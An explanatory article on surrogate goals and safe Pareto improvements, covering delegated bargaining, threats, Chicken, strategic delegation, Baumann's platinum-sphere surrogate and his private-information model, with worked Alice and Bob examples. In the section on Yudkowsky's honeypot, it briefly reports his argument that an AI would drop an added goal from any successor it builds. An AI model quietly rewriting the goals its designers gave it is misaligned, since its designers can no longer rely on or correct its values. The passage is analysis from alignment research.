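# Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements: redirecting threats and making failed bargains less harmful

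## Threats, failed bargains and choosing what an agent wants

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives to an agent acting for them, chosen so that frustrating it hurts nobody. The hope is that anyone trying to extort something from the agent will threaten this goal instead of the things its owner really cares about. A safe Pareto improvement is a more general device. The parties to a conflict change the instructions they give their agents so that each party ends up at least as well off as it would have been, however the agents would otherwise have handled the conflict. Both ideas come from research on conflict between AI systems, but the theory also allows for other kinds of agents, such as a government commission or a firm's manager.

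The principal is the party whose interests are at stake, and its representative is the person or AI agent that bargains for it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) suppose that each principal trusts its representative to play well, and would by default just tell it to do the best it can. Much of the economics of delegation concerns agents who have their own interests and need watching. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume a loyal representative, which leaves only the conflict with the other side.

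### Payoffs, dominated actions and equilibrium

Game theorists represent a conflict as a payoff table. Each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice. Each combination of actions is called an outcome, and it gives each player a number called a payoff, where higher is better. Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

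| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Cooperating is therefore a strictly dominated action, meaning that another available action gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. Game theorists usually assume that competent players never choose such an action, so it can be removed from the table. Another action may then be dominated in the smaller table and can be removed too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, which gives each player 2, even though both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

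That surviving outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by switching alone. Here, switching to Cooperate would lower a player's payoff from 2 to 1. Players may also choose at random with fixed odds, and the same condition then applies to their average payoffs. A strictly dominated action never appears in a Nash equilibrium.

If players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can sign a binding contract to cooperate, both can see that it is an improvement, because they accept that they would otherwise have defected. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, contrast this with games in which the players cannot agree on what would have happened without the contract. Their standard example is Chicken.

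### Chicken, and how two competent players crash

Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare or swerve. The numbers below come from part of a larger game in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper, in which two countries claim the same oil-rich desert and the worst outcome is war.

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Neither action is dominated, because daring is better against a driver who swerves and swerving is better against a driver who dares. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random and dare one time in four. They then crash one time in sixteen, and each gets an average payoff of 0.75, which is less than the 1 they would get if both swerved.

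Suppose the row driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will dare. Daring is then worth 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.5 on average and swerving is worth 0.9, so the row driver dares. The column driver thinks the same about the row driver and also dares, so both get −3. Both calculated correctly, but each expected the equilibrium in which the other would swerve. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, and even skilled players face it.

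One might object that because the game is symmetric, sensible players should expect the symmetric equilibrium, in which they choose at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they use a symmetric game only for simplicity. Some games have a focal equilibrium, one that stands out so much that everybody expects it, but they maintain that in many games it is unclear which equilibrium the players should choose. Even if the players did choose at random, they could still crash.

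Tossing a coin for who swerves would pay each driver 1 on average and prevent a crash. But a driver who puts the chance of the other daring below one in five expects more than 1 from daring, and so will regard the coin toss as a loss. If both drivers are that optimistic, no agreement looks good to both of them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that the players may have no idea how the game would go, and that players who do have an opinion have a motive to misreport it, since a driver who claims to be certain of daring is in effect asking for the larger share.

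### Threats

A threat, as the term is used here, is a commitment to harm another party, at a loss to oneself, unless that party meets a demand. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he retreats from the local market. She has no other use for the advertisements. If she would have run them anyway, she would only be announcing ordinary competition.

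Suppose that Bob's retreat would move $300 of profit from him to Alice, and that the advertisements would cost him $500.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens and Bob retreats | +300 | −300 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, the advertisements run | −100 | −500 |

The last row is worse for both than either of the others, but they can still reach it by reasonable steps. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will yield, so she expects the threat to gain her $100 on average (half of $300 minus half of $100), and she makes it. Bob thinks there is a 40% chance that she means it, so he expects refusing to cost him $200 on average, compared with $300 for retreating, and he refuses. If Alice did mean it, she loses $100 and his business is damaged. Each misjudged the other's resolve, much as the drivers did.

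Once Bob has refused, running the advertisements would cost Alice $100 and gain her nothing in this dispute, so her threat has force only if she has bound herself beforehand or Bob believes she has. The need to protect a reputation can bind her. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that many people also seem credibly committed by their sense of fairness and their instinct to retaliate. They also imagine software agents whose instructions anyone can verify, which would make commitments firmer.

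Threats are harder to tell apart from ordinary offers than the example suggests. A supplier who withholds goods until the customer pays also makes something unpleasant conditional on a demand. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, calls it "quite difficult" to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides. Any scheme in which an agent treats threats differently has to deal with this problem.

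### Giving a representative preferences unlike one's own

A principal who delegates decides what the representative wants, and can sometimes do better by giving it preferences that differ from the principal's own. Economists call this strategic delegation when the preferences are chosen for how they change what others do. John Vickers applied the idea to the theory of the firm in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd worked it out for owners who write their managers' pay contracts in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

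In their main model, two firms sell the same product. The owners choose their managers' contracts, then each manager sees both contracts and decides how much to produce. A contract tells the manager to maximise α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue, where the owner picks the weight α. The manager then behaves like a profit-maximiser whose unit cost is α times the true one, so paying for sales makes a manager produce more. The rival's manager expects this and does best by producing less.

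In a market where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make, Fershtman and Judd's equations give the following results, leaving out the managers' pay.

| Contracts | Outputs | Price | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both owners reward profit only | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| Only the first owner rewards sales (α = 0.625) | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| Both owners reward sales (α = 0.7) | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |

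The first owner cares only about profit, but earns more by hiring a manager who cares about something else. This raises the owner's profit by 50 and lowers the rival's by 175, and the rival has every reason to do the same. Once both have done so, they earn less than when they started, while their customers benefit. Neither owner can sensibly stop, because one who went back to rewarding profit alone would earn even less, 256. This works only if the contracts are visible, and Fershtman and Judd note that each owner will want its manager's incentives to be common knowledge. They also find that the direction of the distortion depends on the market. When firms compete by setting prices for differentiated products, owners pay their managers to keep sales low, because a high price at one firm encourages the other to raise its own.

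A principal can do something similar in Chicken. Suppose one principal sends a driver who values a crash at 1 instead of −3. This driver does better by daring than by swerving, whatever the other driver does. The other driver sees this and swerves, so the first driver's principal gets 2. If both principals send such drivers, the drivers are certain to crash.

### Changing preferences in order to cooperate

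Preference changes can also help everyone. Amartya Sen suggested in 1974, and the sociologist Werner Raub worked out in 1990, that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma might do better by adopting other preferences. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain the proposal in terms of delegation. Each principal tells its representative to adopt what Sen and Raub call Assurance Game preferences, for instance these:

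| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each representative now ranks mutual cooperation first and exploiting a cooperator second, the reverse of the original table. It still prefers mutual defection to being exploited. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one, but both representatives prefer mutual cooperation, so the principals can reasonably expect that outcome, which gives each a true payoff of 3 instead of 2.

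The arrangement is also stable, because neither principal can exploit the other. Suppose the second principal tries to by leaving its representative with the ordinary preferences. That representative will defect. The first representative will see this and defect too, because its new preferences favor cooperation only if its opponent cooperates. The second principal then gets 2 instead of 3.

Sen and Raub's device cannot deal with a dispute over who should give way. Raub assumes that the principals know how the game would go without the change, and Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as the most important difference from their own problem. The assumption is harmless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but principals about to play Chicken do not know whether they would have got 2, 0 or −3, so they cannot check a proposed set of new preferences against the old result.

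### What makes a change of preferences benign

The reckless driver and the sales-hungry manager both improve their principal's bargaining position at someone else's expense, which encourages the other side to retaliate or copy the tactic. A surrogate goal is supposed to avoid both problems by leaving each side's chances of getting its way unchanged and making failed bargains less harmful.

Making a crash less harmful can leave both principals worse off if the drivers respond by taking more risks. Suppose the principals reduce the damage of a crash from −3 to −1, and the drivers know this and care about damage just as their principals do. The drivers now fear a crash less, so they dare more often. In the random equilibrium, each dares half the time instead of a quarter, they crash one time in four, and the average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If the drivers still fear a crash as if it were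 worth −3, they play as they did before, crash one time in sixteen, and each principal averages 0.875. The improvement depends on representatives who fear an outcome more than their principals have reason to, which is why the proposals change what an agent wants as well as what happens to its principal.

Applied to Alice and Bob, a benign change would replace Bob's loss of $500 in the last row with something close to zero, without changing the odds that his agent gives in. Alice would find threatening him as attractive as before. Bob could still lose the market, and Baumann says explicitly that the idea does nothing about resources lost to extortion. If Bob instead committed his agent never to yield to anyone, he would worsen Alice's position, and Baumann worries that threateners would then have a reason to punish people for such moves by harming the things they really value. Oesterheld and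 colleagues point to another advantage of leaving the bargaining position alone, which is that nobody has to work out what it is. If Bob offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him in peace, he would have to estimate how she would otherwise have behaved, and players in these situations are bad at that.

### Where the idea came from

According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a short history on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the Center in 2016. Baumann published the first post about them in December 2017 and coined the name, crediting Oesterheld with raising the idea in conversation. The AI alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently came up with something similar. His *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) describes an added goal that would serve as a "honeypot" for extortion, and argues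 that it would fail as a patch. Formal work began with a paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer that introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement". It appeared in short form at a 2021 conference on multi-agent systems and later at full length in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and Clifton applied the idea to computer programs that act for the players and renegotiate bad outcomes. In 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied what players can achieve if they can also pay each other or destroy some of their own winnings, and Oesterheld and colleagues used language models to run what they believe to be the first experiments on the idea.

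## How a surrogate goal redirects a threat

### From a death threat to a platinum sphere

In Baumann's original example, the target wants money but cares even more about staying alive. A threatener can therefore demand money and threaten to kill the target otherwise. If the target refuses, perhaps suspecting a bluff, and the threatener was serious, the target dies and the threatener has committed murder without getting the money.

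To guard against this, the target acquires a strong dislike of something irrelevant. Baumann's example is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. He writes the target's original preferences as a utility function U, which scores every outcome by how much the target wants it, and the new preferences as U′ = U + V. V is very negative for any outcome in which the sphere exists and zero for all others. U is still in the sum, so the target wants to live as much as before.

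The target must then respond to threats to make the sphere as it would have responded to threats to its life. If it would have paid seven times out of ten to stay alive, it should pay seven times out of ten to prevent the sphere. It must also convince threateners that it has changed, because they act on what they believe the target cares about. A convinced threatener can demand money by threatening to make the sphere, with the same chance of success as if it had threatened the target's life. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the sphere is made and the target is horrified but still alive.

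People cannot easily give themselves a surrogate goal. Baumann suggests, though he calls it debatable, that people's anger when someone burns a flag or a holy book may work a bit like one, since the country or religion itself comes to no harm. He thinks AI systems are more realistic candidates, because a developer could include the extra goal from the start. In his example, an AI controls valuable resources and has learned what people value by observing them. Another AI seeking those resources could look for the most effective way to violate human preferences, such as killing people, and threaten to do it.

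The target may need to change only how it responds to threats, not what it wants in general. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's 2026 plan of work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes this narrower change. He calls a target's policy concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to a threat against its original goals that is equally credible and practically as burdensome for the threatener to carry out.

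### Alice, Bob and a hundred dollars to burn

In an example with invented figures, Alice demands $150 from Bob's agent. If the agent refuses, she will spend $100 on advertisements that cost Bob $300. The agent gives in 70% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses. Bob has also given his agent the surrogate goal of stopping Alice from burning her own money, so she can threaten either to run the advertisements or to burn her money.

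| Alice's threat | Agent gives in (70%) | Agent refuses (30%) | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisements | Alice +150, Bob −150 | Alice −100, Bob −300 | +75 | −195 |
| Burn $100 | Alice +150, Bob −150 | Alice −100, Bob 0 | +75 | −105 |

Alice gains an average of 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = $75 from either threat. Bob loses an average of 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 300 = $195 if she threatens advertisements, and 0.7 × 150 = $105 if she threatens to burn money. The $90 difference comes entirely from the times his agent refuses, because when it gives in he loses $150 under either threat.

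The agent has to treat the burning of $100 as a loss of $300, the same loss the advertisements would cause. When Alice threatens to run advertisements, the agent sometimes refuses to pay because it cannot tell whether she is bluffing. If it thinks she will run them with probability p, refusing costs Bob $300p on average, which is less than the $150 she demands whenever p is below one half. The agent has to reason about the fire in the same way. If it treated the fire as a loss of only $100, it would refuse every time, since even a certain fire would be a smaller loss than paying $150. Alice would expect this and go back to threatening advertisements.

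The fire would not harm Bob, so he would gain by secretly telling his agent to ignore it. Alice has to be confident that he has not done so, which is one reason the proposal suits software whose goals others can inspect.

### Conditions on the new goal

Baumann wants the new goal to not interfere with the agent's other activities, to stay separate from its original goals, to be credible, and to leave the agent about as attractive to threaten as before.

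An agent with an extra goal may waste effort on it when nobody is threatening anything. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that an agent that dislikes burning money might campaign against art installations that burn banknotes to protest against capitalism. Baumann suggests choosing something so rare that the agent will hardly ever encounter it. Platinum spheres of an exact size rarely occur in nature, and the goal could also specify a temperature or a complicated shape. Alternatively, the agent could dislike the sphere only when someone makes it to carry out a threat. This is cleaner, but the agent must then recognise threats reliably, and Baumann thinks that teaching machine-learning systems to do so may be a critical problem.

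If the new goal overlaps with the original one, a single threat can hit both. A target whose surrogate goal is to prevent murder gains nothing, because a death threat still works and now hits both goals. Even when the goals are unrelated, a threatener who wants to apply as much pressure as possible may threaten both to kill the target and to make the sphere. This can happen even if the target cares more about the sphere than about death. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate with no upper limit. If bigger spheres are worse, for instance, a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one. Burning money has this property too, since Alice can threaten to burn $200 without adding a threat that involves the advertisements.

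A threatener who does not believe that the target has adopted a surrogate goal will keep threatening the original goal. Baumann argues that this leaves the target no worse off than it would have been without the surrogate goal, because it still has its original goals and still reacts to threats against them. But a surrogate goal that doesn't interfere with the agent's other goals is harder to make credible. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers learn what an agent wants largely from what it does, and an agent that never devotes resources to its surrogate goal gives them little evidence that it has one.

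Baumann calls the remaining condition threatener-neutrality. Suppose Bob also makes his agent tougher when he makes the change, so that it gives in to either kind of threat only half the time. Alice's average falls from $75 to 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = $25, which gives her a reason to punish Bob for making the change. When he is deciding whether to make it, he does not yet care whether she burns money, so she can deter him only with something that actually harms him, such as the advertisements.

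Making threats more attractive is also a mistake. If the agent gave in to the burning threat 90% of the time, Alice would average $125 per threat and Bob would lose an average of $135, down from $195 without the surrogate goal. But threatening Bob would be much more profitable, so people who previously didn't think it worth the trouble might start. If the number of threats rose by half, Bob would be worse off than with no surrogate goal at all.

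Baumann thinks that, despite the risk of punishment, a firm commitment never to give in or an intrinsic desire to punish extortionists might be worth having. He suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any retaliation falls on the surrogate.

### When both threats work equally well

Alice earns $75 on average from either threat, so she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that she might keep threatening what Bob really cares about. If she chose by tossing a coin, Bob would lose $150 on average, and half of the surrogate goal's benefit would be gone.

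One proposal is for Bob to commit his agent to give in slightly or much less often to threats against the original goal. If the agent gives in to the advertising threat 69% of the time, that threat is worth $72.50 to Alice, while the burning threat is still worth $75. She does better by threatening to burn money, and as long as she notices this, she is no worse off than before Bob made the change.

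The trouble comes if she does not notice, or is too incompetent to respond. She then goes on threatening advertisements, the agent refuses more often, and Bob suffers the real harm more often than if he had done nothing. With the same figures as before:

| How often the agent gives in to the advertising threat | What that threat is worth to Alice | What she gains by switching to the burning threat | Bob's average loss if she does not switch |
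|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $75 | $0 | $195 |
| 69% | $72.50 | $2.50 | $196.50 |
| 50% | $25 | $50 | $225 |
| Never | −$100 | $175 | $300 |

Bob loses little from a one-point difference, but Alice might easily overlook $2.50, or have some minor reason to like the advertisements that outweighs it. A large difference is hard to overlook, but Bob loses a lot if she does.

Another remedy is to make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for the threatener, as DiGiovanni does. Suppose the agent responds to the burning of $99 as it would to $100 worth of advertisements. The burning threat is then worth 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 99 = $75.30 to Alice. The agent still answers the advertising threat as before, so Bob loses nothing extra if Alice ignores the surrogate. However, threatening him becomes 30 cents more profitable, and DiGiovanni allows that the threatener's demands might rise very slightly as a result.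 Baumann likewise thinks an "infinitesimally small concession" would be enough if neither side had private information. If Alice knows more about her own costs than Bob does, he may have to concede more.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested the version without either remedy, in which the agent gives in equally often to both threats. They chose it partly because they expected it to be harder to implement, since the agent has to match a specific pattern of behaviour, and they think their methods would be easy to extend.

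### Refusing, paying off and redirecting

More simply, Bob could commit his agent never to give in to a threat. If Alice learns of this in time and believes it, she has no reason to threaten him, and he loses nothing, compared with $105 under the surrogate goal. If she threatens him anyway, because she thinks the commitment is a bluff or because she has already bound herself, the advertisements run and he loses $300. With these figures, refusing is better than the surrogate goal if the chance that she goes ahead is below 35%, but Bob has to estimate that chance. A credible refusal also costs Alice the $75 she would otherwise have made, so it carries the risk of punishment too.

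Bob could instead pay her to leave him alone. She would accept anything above $75, and he would do better than with the surrogate goal if he paid less than $105, so $90 would suit them both. But he would have to guess how she would otherwise behave. If he offers $60, she refuses and makes the threat. If he pays $90 and she never intended to threaten him, he has given the money away for nothing.

| What Bob does | What he has to judge correctly | Result for Alice | Result for Bob |
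|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every threat | Whether Alice will back down | $0 if she backs down, −$100 if not | $0 if she backs down, −$300 if not |
| Pays $90 in advance | What threatening him is worth to her | +$90 | −$90 |
| Adopts the surrogate goal and she uses it | What each threat would cost her | +$75 on average, as before | −$105 on average |

With a surrogate goal, Bob needs only a rough idea of what the advertisements would cost Alice, so he can choose a surrogate that costs about the same.

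DiGiovanni argues that leaving both sides' demands unchanged avoids two ways an attempt to reduce conflict can backfire. A party that demands more makes a clash more likely, and one that demands less lets others exploit it. This seems a good reason for Bob to prefer a surrogate goal when he does not trust his own prediction of what Alice will do. If he were sure she would back down, he would do better to refuse.

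### Burnt money and other surrogates

Burning money suits this dispute well because it does Bob no harm, people rarely do it for other reasons, and Bob can match its cost to that of the advertisements to the dollar. The instructions need careful wording, though, because "burning money" can also mean wasting it. Oesterheld and colleagues noticed that some language models took it that way and gave in to threats that were merely pointless. Their instructions for spotting a surrogate threat therefore specify that the threatener must be burning their own banknotes.

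Baumann uses the platinum sphere only to explain the idea, and it would be a poor choice in practice. A solid sphere of that size weighs nearly 900 kg, and the metal would cost tens of millions of dollars. A robber with a knife can frighten people for far less money and would ignore the sphere. Baumann also warns that spheres might become easier to make as mining improves, or harder if other industries use up the platinum. The difficulty also varies between threateners. He would like a surrogate that gets easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does, while remaining separate from it. This might require a rule that assigns a different surrogate goal to each set of circumstances.

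He also considers having the agent leave the details open by declaring that it cares about whatever surrogate it would have chosen if it had been able to figure everything out. But nobody can threaten a goal without knowing what it is, so this would work only if the threatener could also figure out what the surrogate is. Otherwise, threateners may go back to threatening the original goal.

Two threats that cost Alice the same can differ in their effects. Suppose the advertisements would also hurt Bob's supplier, who would press him to settle. A fire would put no pressure on the supplier, so Alice might gain less by threatening one. Or suppose Bob could counter her advertisements with a campaign of his own. He could do nothing comparable about the fire, so it isn't obvious how his agent should respond to it. Oesterheld and colleagues raise both kinds of difficulty and leave them to future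 work.

People who share a goal need to coordinate their choice of surrogate goals. A target's relatives also want the target to live, so a death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one surrogate goal puts pressure on only one of them, and a threatener may prefer the death threat because it affects them all. If people whose interests overlap only partly adopt the same surrogate goal, they expose themselves to threats that would otherwise have concerned somebody else. Baumann's ideal is a mapping that preserves the distances between goals, so that the more similar two people's goals are, the more similar their surrogates. He admits that it is unclear how a large number of agents would settle on such a mapping when the choice of surrogate is so arbitrary. Some might also prefer not to follow it, for instance because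 an unusual surrogate goal might attract fewer threats.

Baumann's most ambitious suggestion is to choose a surrogate goal that the principal would be glad to see violated. Bob might tell his agent to treat Alice giving $100 to a charity he supports as harmful. If bargaining failed, the charity would get the money. The agent would have to treat such gifts as harmful only when Alice used them as threats, since otherwise it would try to prevent donations that Bob wants. Baumann says this variant seems particularly brittle.

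### Yudkowsky's separation from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky arrived at a similar device while thinking about accidents as well as extortion. He worries about what he calls hyperexistential risks, in which an AI system would bring about something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes that an AI's design should be far from any design that could do this, so that no simple fault turns it into one.

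An AI that contained a complete and exact description of human values would violate the principle. If a cosmic ray flipped the one bit that controlled the sign of its utility function, the AI would start working towards the worst world humans can conceive of. A threatener could also use the description, because it identifies the outcome the AI would give up the most to avoid.

The "honeypot" is an addition to the AI's goals that ranks something trivial as the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a certain long number written on it. An AI whose goals had been reversed would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to write out the number.

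The same addition can hardly work well both as a target for a reversed AI and as a surrogate goal. To attract a reversed AI, the piece of paper has to rank below everything else, including the torture of everyone alive. But the paper is so easy to produce that almost anyone could threaten to make it, and an AI that considered it the worst thing in the world would hand over almost anything to prevent that. As a surrogate goal, it therefore badly fails Baumann's test of neutrality.

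Baumann also mentions an approach to reversed goals from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had asked whether any utility function gives good results when an AI maximises it and avoids bad ones when an AI minimises it. Armstrong proposed picking two excellent outcomes and scoring one 1, the other −1 and everything else 0. An AI that works properly aims for the first, and one whose utility function has its sign reversed aims for the second. Armstrong adds that this depends on assumptions about which gambles between outcomes the AI can create.

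Yudkowsky himself objects that the AI would not keep the honeypot. The AI would realise that nobody would ever write out the number if the AI did not mind, so it would leave this dislike out of any successor it built. Baumann thinks a commitment to keep the new goal could solve this. Yudkowsky considers fixing it by choosing an event that people do not care about but that would happen at least once anyway. The designers would then have to give this event so little weight that the AI spent only a little effort on preventing it.

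He prefers a more basic solution, at least for the first advanced AI systems, which he thinks should carry out limited tasks. Such a system would never contain a full description of human values, and would lack the parts that identify fates worse than death. It would avoid large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them. If people trained it by labelling examples, they would give death and everything worse than death the same label. Reversing its goals could not make it seek torture, because it would not distinguish torture from death. For the same reason, a threatener would get no more out of it by threatening torture than by threatening death.

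Yudkowsky thinks designers can keep an AI this far from causing outcomes worse than death because those outcomes are a small target, which an AI would have to identify to hit. He does not think they can keep it equally far from causing ordinary catastrophes, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it.

Baumann wants to give threateners a harmless target to protect an AI that has learned what people value in general. Yudkowsky instead concludes that early systems should not try to learn all of human values.

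Two readers questioned this solution in comments on Yudkowsky's article. One pointed out that such an AI would be indifferent between human extinction and something worse, and would do nothing for a severely ill person who was begging to die. The other doubted that a system could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, because to find out that someone values not being in pain, it has to compare that state with being in pain.

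## When the two threats are not equally attractive

In the example of Alice and Bob, burning $100 costs Alice as much as running $100 worth of advertisements, so each threat is worth $75 to her. Real threats would seldom match this closely. A smear campaign might lose Alice some of her customers, and burning banknotes might alarm her bank. Baumann points out that a threatener might find the platinum sphere more attractive than murder simply because death threats are illegal. Bob has to choose the surrogate, even though Alice can usually judge these drawbacks better than he can.

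The table below uses the earlier figures (a demand of $150, an agent that gives in 70% of the time, and advertisements that do $300 of harm). It adds a cost, known only to Alice, that she pays if she carries out the threat.

| Alice's secret extra cost | Worth of the advertising threat | Worth of the burning threat | Bob's average loss without the surrogate goal | Bob's average loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
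| $30 for burning money | $75 | $66 | $195 | $195 |
| $50 for running advertisements | $60 | $75 | $195 | $105 |
| $300 for running advertisements | −$15 | $75 | $0 | $105 |

If burning money secretly costs Alice $30, she keeps threatening Bob with advertisements, and the surrogate goal doesn't help him. She would never have threatened him if the advertisements secretly cost her $300, but the surrogate goal then gives her a threat worth making. She may also demand more if the surrogate threat costs her too little to carry out, because she has less to lose if Bob refuses.

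In his 2018 post on the challenges of surrogate goals, Baumann lists private information as the first obstacle. Both sides have it. The target, for instance, may know better than the threatener how bad an executed threat would be compared with giving in. The surrogate may then seem the better thing to threaten given what the target knows, but the worse one given what the threatener knows, in which case the threatener keeps threatening the original goal. In a longer version of the post, Baumann adds that carrying out a threat can be useful in itself. A punch in the face hurts, but it may also knock the victim out and end the fight. If the victim's surrogate goal is to avoid a light tap on the chest, the attacker still has a reason to prefer the punch.

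Baumann proposes making the surrogate more attractive to threateners than it would otherwise need to be, so that they still choose it when some of their private information favours the original goal. This weakens the target's bargaining position. In December 2019 he wrote two short notes, each with a mathematical model. One is about costs that only the threatener knows, and the other is about a threatener who is unsure how well her threats would work.

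### Costs that only the threatener knows

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) starts with a two-stage game. The target decides whether to hand over an amount R. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat, which would reduce the target's payoff by T and the threatener's by C. T is larger than both R and C. If C is positive and both sides know it, the threatener has no reason to follow through after a refusal, so the target refuses and the threat isn't carried out.

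To make threats credible, Baumann replaces the known cost with a payoff θ that only the threatener knows. θ might be positive if, for instance, carrying out the threat protects a valuable reputation. The threatener carries out the threat if θ is at least zero, and the target gives in if the probability of that, multiplied by T, is greater than R.

A surrogate goal gives her two such payoffs: θO for carrying out a threat against the original goal and θS for carrying out one against the surrogate. The target loses T in the first case and nothing in the second. Baumann assumes that the threatener has no doubt that the surrogate goal is real. She simply threatens whichever goal would cost her less to harm, so she picks the surrogate when θS > θO. If p is the probability that she carries out the threat, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

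p × T × P(θS > θO),

where P(θS > θO) is the probability that the surrogate is the cheaper one to harm.

To find out what the target gives up, Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for how two parties might split the benefits of a deal. It selects the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without one. He assumes that without a deal each side suffers a fraction α of the damage from an executed threat, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how credible the threat is. The target then gains αT − R from a deal and the threatener gains αC + R. The product is largest when these gains are equal, which gives R = α(T − C)/2. Every dollar that the surrogate takes off the threatener's cost therefore adds α/2 dollars to what the target pays. Averaged over everything the threatener might know, the target's loss is

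α × E[(θS − θO)⁺] / 2,

where E means the average and the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, because she would then ignore the surrogate.

In Baumann's example, both payoffs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. θO has an average of 0 and θS an average of μ, so a higher μ makes the surrogate more attractive to threateners. The probability that a threatener targets the surrogate is Φ(μ/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The average of (θS − θO)⁺ is μΦ(μ/√2) + e^(−μ²/4)/√π. Baumann plots the resulting gain and loss separately and does not work out the best μ for the target, which is the one that maximizes the gain minus the loss.

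For Alice and Bob, suppose T is $300, p is 30%, α is 1, and each of Alice's two costs has a spread of $20 that Bob cannot see. The advertisements cost her $100 on average. A perfect surrogate goal would save Bob 0.3 × $300 = $90 per threat.

| Average cost to Alice of the surrogate threat | Chance that she uses it | Harm Bob avoids | Extra that Bob pays | Net benefit to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
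| $120 | 24% | $22 | $2 | $20 |
| $100 | 50% | $45 | $6 | $39 |
| $80 | 76% | $68 | $12 | $56 |
| $60 | 92% | $83 | $21 | $62 |
| $40 | 98% | $88 | $30 | $58 |
| $20 | almost 100% | $90 | $40 | $50 |

Bob does best with a surrogate that costs Alice about $60, and he keeps roughly two thirds of the $90. In the earlier example, his agent treated burning $100 as a $300 loss, or $3 per dollar burnt. It should now treat burning $60 as a $300 loss, or $5 per dollar. Even when the two threats cost the same on average, Bob pays $6 more than before, because Alice can now choose whichever is cheaper for her. So with private information, matching the average costs does not make a surrogate goal neutral.

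The result depends heavily on how uncertain Bob is. If the spread is only $5, the best surrogate costs Alice about $85 and Bob keeps $81 of the $90. If the spread is $50, the best surrogate costs her a little under $50 and he keeps $38. At $100 he keeps just $17, and the best surrogate is again almost as expensive as the advertisements, because a concession big enough to sway most threateners would cost him more than it saved. Bob keeps a larger share of the possible saving when the stakes are high. If the advertisements would cost him $3,000 and the spread is $20, the best surrogate costs Alice about $28 and he keeps 95% of the possible saving. Baumann also expects surrogate goals to remain worthwhile when T is large, which is the case he cares about most.

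Baumann also says that, depending on T, p and α, a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile however attractive or unattractive the target makes it. This doesn't follow in his bell-curve example. If Bob chooses a very expensive surrogate, the few people who use it find it only slightly cheaper than the advertisements. Bob then avoids the harm in those cases and pays almost nothing extra, so the net benefit is tiny but positive. Baumann's claim could hold if extreme costs are more common than a bell curve allows, or if the surrogate goal is itself expensive to set up.

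Some of the model's assumptions are hard to reconcile. What the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat is secret when she picks one, but the Nash formula assumes that both sides know it. The formula also assumes that bargainers always reach a deal, whereas the surrogate goal is useful only when they don't. Baumann calls his assumption about what happens without a deal debatable, and says he is mostly interested in the qualitative pattern. He also holds p and α fixed, although a threat would presumably be more credible if the threatener lost less by carrying it out.

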